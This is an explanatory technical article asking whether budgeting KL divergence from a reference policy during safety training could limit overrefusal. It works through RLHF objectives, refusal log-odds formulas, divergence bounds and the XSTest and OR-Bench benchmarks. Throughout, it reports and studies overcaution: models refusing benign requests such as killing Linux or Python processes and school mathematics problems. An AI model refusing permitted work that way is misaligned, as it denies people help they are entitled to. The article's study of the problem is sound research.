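# Limiting overrefusal by budgeting how far safety training moves a model from its reference policy

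## What overrefusal and a divergence budget are

Overrefusal occurs when an AI language model refuses a request it should have answered. It is a side effect of safety training, in which engineers teach a chat model to turn down requests for help with violence, fraud and other harms. The model often learns to turn down harmless requests as well. A divergence budget is a proposed way to limit overrefusal by capping how far safety training may move the model from its earlier version. Engineers already measure this movement, usually as KL divergence, and most of them penalise it. How well a budget would limit overrefusal depends on how closely that measure is linked to false refusals.

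Programmers "kill" a process when they force a running program to stop. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, reproduces an early chat model's reply to a user who wanted to kill a Linux process. The model would not explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Later in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user kill the Python processes on a server. For *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 300 harmless questions around alarming words of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused 45.7% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 15.3%.

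Figures like these are overrefusal rates, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses. The rate depends heavily on which benign prompts are tested. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OR-Bench* that ordinary prompts drawn at random produce very few refusals. Researchers therefore test on borderline prompts, which are benign but resemble harmful ones in wording or topic.

Training is only one source of false refusals. Lambert also blames the system prompt (instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), separate safety filters, and the guidelines for the people who prepare training data. A divergence budget acts only on the trained model. It could not stop the safety classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 from blocking some benign uses, which Anthropic says they will continue to do.

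Overrefusal has decreased since 2023, but it still happens. Anthropic reported very low overrefusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics that its usage policy covers. On cybersecurity coding tests, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

### Policy, reference policy and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses, the model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Engineers measure how far the model has changed by comparing it with a frozen copy, the *reference policy*. This is usually the model as it was after it learned to follow instructions, though Lambert notes in *Regularization*, another chapter of the same textbook, that an earlier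 checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also be used.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The value is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers estimate the value by sampling responses from P and averaging log P(y) − log Q(y).

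KL divergence is not a true distance because swapping P and Q changes its value. *Reverse KL* is KL(policy || reference), averaged over responses from the trained policy. It is large when the trained policy often gives responses that the reference policy would almost never give, such as a refusal to discuss Python processes. *Forward KL* is KL(reference || policy), averaged over responses from the reference policy. It is large when the trained policy almost never gives answers that the reference policy often gives. If the trained policy starts refusing more often, both increase, but by different amounts.

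### The penalised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most early chat models, starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons, that is, a second network that gives any response a score. They then train the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) || π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response sampled from the policy π. The first term is the average score from the reward model r. The second is the reverse KL from the reference policy π_ref, multiplied by the penalty coefficient β (beta). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this objective on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps some variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward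 model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. They also found that letting the policy move further from the reference brought higher reward but less natural text. As of 2026, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain this kind of training.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

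π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward, and a smaller beta allows larger shifts.

Three training algorithms recur in this field, and they handle the penalty differently.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples responses and makes those that score better than expected more likely. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO also clips each update, so that the objective gains nothing from moving a choice's probability more than, say, 20% in either direction from its value in the policy that generated the samples. Clipping limits each update but not the total change over many updates, so language-model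 trainers also subtract the KL penalty against the reference policy from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word).

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), omits the value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper) and compares each response's score with the group average. It adds the KL term directly to the training loss rather than to the reward.

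Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward, and then fitted the policy to pairs consisting of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

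where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, in each case compared with the reference policy. For a harmful prompt in a safety dataset, y_w would typically be a refusal.

### The price and the quantity

Beta sets the penalty for each nat of divergence, while a divergence budget caps the total number of nats. With a fixed beta, the total depends on how much reward the model can gain by diverging, just as emissions under a pollution tax, unlike a cap, depend on how profitable emitting is.

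Reward enters the exact solution only as r divided by beta, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Suppose the reference policy refuses a prompt 10% of the time, beta is 1, all refusals earn one score, and all answers earn another. If refusing earns one point more than answering, the optimal policy refuses 23% of the time and diverges from the reference by 0.07 nats. If refusing earns four points more, it refuses 86% of the time and diverges by 1.58 nats, more than twenty times as much with the same beta.

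Divergence also depends on the choice of training prompts and the length of training. On a prompt where every response earns the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so adding many such prompts lowers the average divergence without changing the optimal policy on the others. A run starts at zero divergence and ends wherever the engineers stop it, which may be well short of the optimum. In DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap between y_w and y_l widens, so on pairs with consistent labels, further training tends to keep moving the policy away from the reference at any beta.

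Holding all of these constant would still not determine the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to a standard scale and found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. In some experiments they therefore adjusted beta during the run to move KL towards a chosen target. Schulman and colleagues, who measured KL from the previous policy in robotics and game-playing tasks, had earlier found it hard to choose a single beta that works well across problems, or even throughout one run.

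A given beta also means different things in different algorithms. PPO's per-token deductions add up over a response, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out may indirectly penalise long responses. GRPO, as defined in DeepSeekMath, averages the penalty over the tokens of each response. A cap in nats is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified as per response or per token. The cap also needs a fixed reference policy. In iterative GRPO, each new round takes the current policy as its reference, so the measured divergence returns to zero even though the model is no closer to where it began.

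### Why refusal training spills over

Early explanations of overrefusal focused on alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) attributed it to lexical overfitting, in which a model that has seen "killing" mostly in harmful training prompts learns to refuse prompts containing the word, whatever they mean. Shi and colleagues examined the internals of two models and found much the same shortcut. When a model had to label a sentence safe or unsafe, the word "kill" affected the label about as much when the sentence was about killing a Python process as when it was about killing a person. A system prompt stressing safety made the shortcut stronger.

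Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that even innocuous cues can cause overrefusal. One of their examples is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can also learn to refuse on cues like "Can you help me" and "create a video". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

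To test this idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training prompt and leave the rest unchanged. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o was willing to answer. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model from which a third party had removed most refusals. The model refused 3.6% of the sanitised prompts before this training, and all of them after training on only harmful prompts and refusals. Adding benign examples, with four times the weight of the harmful ones, lowered the rate only to 71%. The researchers also paraphrased the sanitised prompts in three steps, each further from the original wording. At the furthest step, the model trained with benign examples refused 45%, which fits the claim that closeness to the training prompts drives the refusals. The model trained without benign examples still refused 96%.

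On this account, the remedy is to train the model to answer prompts containing the triggers. On the same Llama 3 model, 248 benign examples built from the triggers reduced overrefusal far more than about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca, but only 1% when trained with the matched examples. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before safety training. The model also became slightly less safe. On one of the harmful benchmarks, the share of prompts that got past it rose from 1.4% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

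The mathematics result doesn't fit the theory well. Arithmetic word problems have almost nothing in common with a request to steal documents from an office. A model that refuses 96% of the word problems seems to have learned to refuse nearly everything, and specific cues explain that less well than they explain the refusal of a question about filing cabinets. Both kinds of spillover may be occurring, and a single overrefusal rate can't distinguish between them.

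### XSTest and OR-Bench

Most studies of overrefusal rely on one of two test sets. XSTest contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others ask about violence in video games, definitions, historical events or the privacy of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The contrasts help detect models that answer everything. Mistral's 7B model fully refused just 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

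Röttger and colleagues read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway, or mixes refusal with an answer. Llama 2's largest chat model, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Its overrefusal rate is thus 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues say XSTest is better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. All its prompts are also short English questions. By 2024 it had become too easy. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3's 70B model answered nearly all the safe prompts properly.

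They responded with OR-Bench, a much larger set of 80,000 benign prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and hate, plus 600 toxic prompts that serve the same purpose as XSTest's contrasts. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one into five that should be safe but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that about 1.8% of the accepted prompts could be toxic, so even a perfect model would not have a refusal rate of exactly zero. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Refusal rates on this subset are high because of how it was selected, so they are a poor guide to how often users meet a refusal.

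Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But these are finished models from eight families, with different data, methods and starting points, so the correlation cannot show how false refusals develop within a single training run.

### The hypothesis

The case for a divergence budget rests on the claim that false refusals stay low until safety training moves a policy past some divergence from its reference, and then climb. If this is right, and the threshold is reasonably stable from one run to the next, an engineer could find it once and keep later runs below it.

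The claim is somewhat plausible because reward-model training shows a similar pattern. Lambert describes overoptimisation in runs where the reward keeps rising with KL divergence while the quality it is meant to measure peaks and then declines. False refusals could be one form of that decline.

There is also good reason to doubt that a budget would limit overrefusal. KL divergence counts every change in the distribution over responses, so a nat from a more formal tone counts the same as a nat from more refusals. Two policies can be equally far from the reference but refuse completely different requests. In the experiment with the two benign datasets, swapping Alpaca for the matched examples cut refusals of mathematics problems from 96% to 1%, but Xue and colleagues compared the two models by refusals and attack success, not by KL. The better model may have stayed closer to its starting point,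 in which case a budget would help, or it may have moved just as far in another direction, in which case a budget would do nothing.

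## How much divergence it takes to change a refusal rate

A model that starts refusing prompts it used to answer must diverge from its reference policy. The minimum divergence for a given rise in the refusal rate depends only on the rates before and after, so an engineer can calculate it without training anything. The same calculation gives the highest refusal rate that a divergence budget allows. For budgets of more than a few nats, that maximum is often 100%.

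### The tilted reference

The exact solution to the penalised objective, π*, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then divided by Z. A short proof shows why no other policy does better. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective J(π), the reference probabilities cancel and leave

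J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π || π* )

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. Dymetman (2026) gives the same proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and points out that if a network cannot represent π* exactly, maximising the objective still means getting as close to π* as the network can, measured by reverse KL.

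The result long predates language models. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists derived it for KL costs in the 2000s, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it, according to Dymetman's companion paper, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) treat the reference policy as a prior belief that the reward updates. They observe that without the penalty, maximising reward collapses the model into a degenerate distribution.

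### Refuse or answer

Suppose that on some benign prompt all answers earn the same reward, and all refusals earn D more than that. Nobody intended this bonus, but a reward model that overrates cautious replies could produce it. Let q be the probability that the reference policy refuses. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all the refusals gives the new refusal rate:

p = q · exp(D/β) / ( 1 − q + q · exp(D/β) )

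The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering:

p/(1−p) = q/(1−q) · exp(D/β)

The log-odds of refusal therefore rise by exactly D/β. Dymetman derives these formulas for a verifier that marks each output valid or invalid, and they also hold with "refusal" in place of "valid".

Tilting multiplies every refusal by one factor and every answer by another, so neither group changes internally. If one refusal was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. All the divergence comes from the shift between the groups:

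KL = p · log( p/q ) + (1−p) · log( (1−p)/(1−q) )

For a prompt that the reference policy refuses 2% of the time, the results are as follows.

| D/β | Refusal rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 53% | 1.38 |
| 5 | 75% | 2.39 |
| 6 | 89% | 3.15 |
| 8 | 98% | 3.77 |

With the penalties engineers use in practice, even a small bonus for refusing can raise the refusal rate sharply. Lambert reports that open-instruct, an open training codebase, uses a fixed beta of 0.05. A bonus of 0.2 then makes D/β equal to 4, which takes this prompt from 2% to 53%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out a more extreme case with a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two responses start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward,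 the optimal policy makes it 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. At that setting, the size of the bonus hardly matters as long as the reward favours refusing.

D depends on both the reward model's error and the true advantage of answering. If a perfect reward would favour answering by two points, a reward model that overrates refusals by one point still favours answering, and refusals fall. They rise only when the error exceeds the true advantage of answering. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the error affects the optimal policy through the exponential of the error divided by beta, so lowering beta quickly magnifies the error's effect.

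### A tipping point in beta, but not in divergence

The log-odds of refusal rise in a straight line as D/β grows. The apparent tipping point comes from converting log-odds into a rate, which gives an S-shaped curve. In the table, raising D/β from 0 to 1 adds 3 percentage points to the refusal rate, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 24. The change would seem even more sudden to engineers who search for a good β by repeatedly halving it. With D fixed at 1, β values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give refusal rates of 5%, 13%, 53% and 98%.

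The refusal rate reaches 50% when beta falls to D / log( (1−q)/q ), where q is the starting rate. This threshold depends on the prompt. It is D/3.89 if the reference policy refuses the prompt 2% of the time, and D/6.91 if it refuses only 0.1% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for any two responses and check it in a small simulation, where one response had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower starting probability. The formula predicted that the optimal policy would switch to the second response at a beta of 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

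The refusal rate may also follow an S-shaped curve over a single training run. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log-probability ratio between any two outcomes changes linearly during training under idealised learning dynamics, which would produce such a curve.

However, the tipping point disappears when the refusal rate is plotted against divergence. The first 0.14 nats raise the refusal rate by 11 percentage points, while the 0.76 nats between 2.39 and 3.15 raise it by only 14. Dymetman shows that the divergence required is a strictly convex function of the refusal rate, so each extra point of refusals requires more divergence than the one before. On a single prompt, then, refusals rise fastest at the start, which is the opposite of the pattern assumed in the case for a divergence budget.

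A threshold in divergence can still appear when the average covers different kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are benign. The reference policy refuses the harmful prompts half the time, and refusing them earns four extra points. The benign prompts have the 2% starting rate and a refusal bonus of one point. At a beta of 1, the average divergence is 0.31 nats, nearly all of it on the harmful prompts, and the benign refusal rate is only 5%. At a beta of 0.25, the average is 1.04 nats and the benign rate is 53%. The harmful prompts account for most of the early divergence, so the benign refusal rate looks flat at first and then climbs. The threshold's position depends on the mix of prompts and on both bonuses, so there is little reason to expect it to stay the same when the training data changes.

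### What a budget guarantees

The figures so far describe the optimal policy. A related inequality holds for any policy, however engineers trained it. The divergence on a prompt splits into three parts:

KL( π || π_ref ) = kl(p, q) + p · KL(refusals) + (1−p) · KL(answers)

The term kl(p, q) is the two-outcome formula above. The other two terms measure how far the wording of the refusals and how far the answers have changed. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least kl(p, q). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which discarding detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. The detail discarded here is everything about a response except whether it is a refusal. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) extends the result to any score between 0 and 1, so a grader could give a partial refusal half a point and the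 bound would still hold.

The same authors show how to apply it to a whole test set. The function kl is jointly convex, meaning that its value at two averages is never more than the average of its values. If p̄ and q̄ are the average refusal rates after and before training, then

kl(p̄, q̄) ≤ average of kl(p, q) ≤ average of KL( π || π_ref )

Engineers must measure divergence and refusal rates on the same prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts used to measure divergence are benign, an average of 0.3 nats over all of them means the average on the benign ones could be as high as 3 nats.

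Xue and colleagues did not report the divergence, but this inequality gives a minimum for it. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, safety training raised the refusal rate from 17% to 59% with matched benign examples, and to nearly 100% with Alpaca. If we treat those rates as probabilities of refusal, the model trained with matched examples must have moved an average of at least 0.44 nats on these prompts, and the Alpaca model at least roughly 1.7. The true figures could be much higher because changes in wording also count, so these minimums don't show which model ended up further from its starting point.

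Pinsker's inequality, the textbook alternative, limits the change in the refusal rate to the square root of half the divergence. It doesn't depend on the starting rate, but it is much looser when that rate is low. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a sharper version for starting rates q below about 13%, where the refusal rate after training is at most q plus the square root of KL / log(1/q). The next table gives the highest refusal rate each bound allows, again from a starting rate of 2%.

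| Divergence on the benign prompts (nats) | Exact bound | Sharper Pinsker | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 18% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 52% |
| 1 | 43% | 53% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the exact bound allows a small divergence to raise refusals substantially. To guarantee that refusals stay below 5%, a budget would have to limit the average divergence on these prompts to 0.016 nats per response. To keep them below 10%, the limit would be 0.084 nats. With so little divergence allowed, small changes in tone or length could use up the budget before the refusal rate changed at all.

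A large enough divergence budget doesn't limit refusals at all. A policy that always refuses, but keeps the reference policy's own mix of refusals, diverges by log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's refusal rate. At a rate of 2%, that is 3.9 nats, so a budget of 4 nats or more allows any refusal rate on such a prompt. The divergence is finite because reverse KL counts only the responses that the trained policy gives, whereas forward KL would grow without limit as answers disappeared. Always refusing takes less divergence on prompts that the reference policy already refuses more often, with 2.3 nats needed at a starting rate of 10% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%. Borderline prompts probably have higher starting rates, so a budget gives the least protection to the prompts most at risk of false refusals.

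*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example with the same ceiling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The formula researchers commonly use for its divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, grows without limit as n increases, but in the example the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. This equals log(1/q) for an outcome with a starting probability q of one half.

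Per-token averages make certain refusal look cheaper still. Spread over a refusal of 100 tokens, 3.9 nats comes to 0.04 nats per token.

### Bounds on the reward

Other published bounds concern the reward, not the refusal rate. Researchers had noticed that the gain in average reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain can grow no faster than this if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, which roughly means extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit of the same order for the true reward under best-of-n sampling.

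Pinsker's inequality for refusals is a special case of the general bound on reward gain. If each refusal scores 1 and each answer scores 0, the "reward gain" is the rise in the refusal rate. Scores between 0 and 1 always satisfy the tail condition, and the bound becomes the square root of KL/2.

A learned reward model may not satisfy this condition. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate errors in the reward when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. Heavy tails cannot break the bound on refusals, because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, but they can make D very large on some prompts. The model is then certain to refuse those prompts at values of beta that look safe on others.

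Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the square-root limit with an exact result. At the optimum, the gain in reward equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. In the 2% example with D/β equal to 4, refusals rise by 51 percentage points. The reward gain divided by β is 4 × 0.507, or 2.03, which matches a reverse KL of 1.38 plus a forward KL of 0.65. The square-root rule is exact when rewards follow a normal distribution, but a choice between refusing and answering gives only two reward values, which is far from normal.

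### How real training departs from the formula

The lower bound on divergence holds however the policy was produced. The log-odds formula assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, that the bonus is known and fixed, and that the reward has only two levels, none of which is true in real training.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training algorithms with the exact optimum on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe replies to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO, GRPO and DPO all achieved substantially less reward than the optimum at every level of divergence tested, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and kept the best run of each. Best-of-n sampling came close to the optimum but needed up to 10,000 responses per prompt. Much of the trained models' divergence evidently came from changes that did not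 increase reward. A real model may therefore show fewer false refusals at a given divergence than the formula predicts.

Some of that extra divergence may come from repeating a stock phrase. Dymetman trained a toy model on sequences of three tokens, which were valid if the first and last tokens matched. About 35% of the reference model's output was valid, spread over nine sequences. The trained model could not represent the link between the first and last tokens, and it lost the reference's mix of valid sequences as beta fell. At a beta of 0.1, it produced a single sequence 97% of the time. A more flexible model that could represent the optimum also collapsed at low beta, though much less when training began from a solution found at a moderate beta. If a chat model behaved this way, its refusals would converge on one sentence. If the reference policy gave that sentence 0.1% of the time, always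 giving it would take 6.9 nats of divergence instead of 3.9.

In GRPO, the effective bonus changes with the refusal rate, because the standard algorithm divides each response's advantage over its group by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that with rewards of 0 and 1, which developers can also use to enforce refusals, the effective bonus is 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the current rate of the rewarded outcome. At a refusal rate of 2% it is 7.1, and at 50% it is 2. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the original size of the bonus, so a reward that slightly favours refusing has nearly the same effect as one that strongly favours it. Sampling limits this somewhat, because groups with no refusals don't push the model to refuse more. With 64 responses per prompt and a 2% refusal rate, about 27% of groups would contain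 no refusals.

Unequal rewards within each group are easier to handle, because GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the log-odds formula applies to any pair of individual responses, whatever the others earn. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the optimal policy's average on any second score using only samples from the reference policy. If that score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, an engineer could predict the refusal rate before training by sampling responses, weighting each by exp(r/β), and computing the weighted share of refusals. In their experiments, predictions of the reward typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of β needed more. Rare refusals would be harder to predict, since a prompt with a 0.1% starting refusal rate would produce about one refusal in 1,000 samples.

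All these calculations treat each prompt separately, which is their most serious gap for overrefusal. Many false refusals come from training on harmful prompts, and the benign prompts affected may never have received any reward. The formula would then predict no change in their refusal rate. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one changes its behaviour on others.

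*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem in DPO. The tilted reference minimizes the DPO loss, but so does any policy that gives the responses in the dataset the same relative probabilities. The loss does not determine the probabilities of other responses. After one training step on a single pair, a response outside the data but similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. With a full dataset, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

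An engineer can still calculate the D/β that would account for the change in refusal rate between the start and end of training. On prompts outside the training data, though, that value applies only to the run it came from, and the engineer can't use it to predict the refusal rate at another β.

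## Measuring divergence from the reference policy

A divergence in nats means little unless engineers also state the reference policy, the prompts, the direction of the KL, how they combined the per-token values in each response, and how they estimated the result from samples. Different choices can put the same trained model well inside a budget or far outside it.

### The choice of reference

The reference policy is usually the instruction-tuned model, but in safety training it can also be the base model, which has only learned to predict text, or the checkpoint from the previous round of safety training.

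Divergence from a base model includes everything the trained model learned while becoming an assistant, such as answering in a chat format and stopping when the answer is complete. Refusals could be a small part of the total, and a budget large enough to allow for the rest would then hardly limit them.

A previous safety checkpoint may already overrefuse. Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts, so suppose that a new round of training starts from a reference that refuses 40% of borderline prompts. By the two-outcome formula, reducing that rate to 2% requires a divergence of at least 0.42 nats. A budget of 0.084 nats, which would keep a model that started at 2% below 10%, would keep this one between 21% and 60%. The engineers would have to exceed the budget to fix the overrefusal.

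Taking a new reference after each round also hides accumulated change. Suppose a model starts with a refusal rate of 2% and goes through three rounds of safety training, each with a budget of 0.084 nats measured from the end of the previous round. Its refusal rate could rise to 10%, then 24%, then 43%. The divergence from the original model would then be at least 1 nat, four times the sum of the three budgets.

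Engineers have reasons to move the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that some recent methods dropped the KL term to improve performance, and that ProRL solved the same problem by periodically resetting the reference. Engineers could do either and still keep the original model for measurement. Lambert shows a GRPO run with a beta of zero that logged its KL from the reference throughout. He also reports that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, include no reference policy, so someone would have to save a checkpoint to measure against.

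A budget chosen for one reference is unlikely to suit another. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the best beta was 0.01 or 0.02 when a model served as its own reference, and larger with a stronger, suitable reference. But a stronger reference did not always help, and these experiments measured general helpfulness, not refusals.

For overrefusal, the most useful reference is probably the instruction-tuned model before any safety training, kept the same across rounds. Even that model may have learned to refuse some prompts from its training data, so its refusal rate on borderline prompts should appear beside every divergence value.

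### The choice of prompts

Averaging over many prompts can hide a complete failure on a few. Suppose that 2% of the prompts in a mix are borderline, and that safety training takes the model from refusing each of them 2% of the time to always refusing them. The divergence on each borderline prompt is then 3.9 nats. If nothing else changes, the average over the whole mix rises by only 0.08 nats, within a budget of 0.1. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about 20 borderline ones, so an engineer might miss the failure there too.

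Measuring divergence only on the harmful training prompts would not help either. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a refusal margin for each borderline prompt as the training loss on a helpful answer minus the loss on a refusal. The margin rises as refusing becomes more likely relative to answering. After one small training step on harmful prompts, the change in the margin depends on how closely the gradient for refusing the borderline prompt aligns with the gradient for refusing the harmful ones. The paper splits this overlap into parts inside and outside a "refusal subspace", and concludes that the step pushes the model towards refusing the borderline prompt. Divergence on borderline prompts therefore needs its own measurement, even if the engineers also penalise divergence on benign prompts.

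*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how far a model diverges from the original model on the data for a new task predicts how much it forgets about other tasks. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed example answers. Forgetting was measured as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and coding. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less and had diverged less from the original model.

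The R-squared of 0.96 usually quoted from this work comes from a much simpler experiment. The researchers trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and tracked how much worse it became at recognising items of clothing. A quadratic curve based on forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and between 34% and 58% for three measures of how far the network's weights had moved. For the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the toy network.

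Even the weaker correlation is with forgetting, not overrefusal. A model that has forgotten how to do something can no longer do it, whereas a model that overrefuses may still have the ability. In extreme cases, the two can look the same on a benchmark. The model from Xue and colleagues that refused 96% of school mathematics problems would have looked as if it had forgotten mathematics. But a model that refuses only questions about killing computer processes could score almost as well as before on general benchmarks, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not count refusals.

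Safety training also differs in its new task, which is to change how the model responds to harmful prompts. A large divergence on those prompts may be what the engineers wanted, and two models with the same divergence there can treat borderline prompts quite differently. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because the set of things a model might forget is too large to test. That reason doesn't apply to overrefusal, since XSTest and OR-Bench supply borderline prompts.

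### Forward and reverse KL in numbers

The next table shows both directions for a prompt that the reference policy refuses 2% of the time. It counts only the shift between refusing and answering, and assumes that the wording of refusals and answers stays the same.

| Refusal rate after training | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 3.20 | 2.16 |
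| 99% | 3.82 | 4.42 |
| 99.9% | 3.90 | 6.67 |

Forward KL has no upper limit, unlike reverse KL, so it is good at detecting a model that has almost stopped answering. It is worse at detecting the early rise in refusals that a budget is supposed to prevent, because it stays below reverse KL until the refusal rate reaches 98%. A forward KL budget also has to be small to be useful, since a budget of 4 nats would still allow the model to refuse 98.5% of the time.

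Forward KL is convenient to track during training because engineers can sample responses from the frozen reference once and score the same responses at every checkpoint. Reusing the responses removes one source of noise from the comparison. Reverse KL requires new responses from each checkpoint, but engineers also need those to count refusals.

Most of this literature calls KL(reference || policy) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call it the reverse. Publishing the formula alongside a KL value makes the direction clear.

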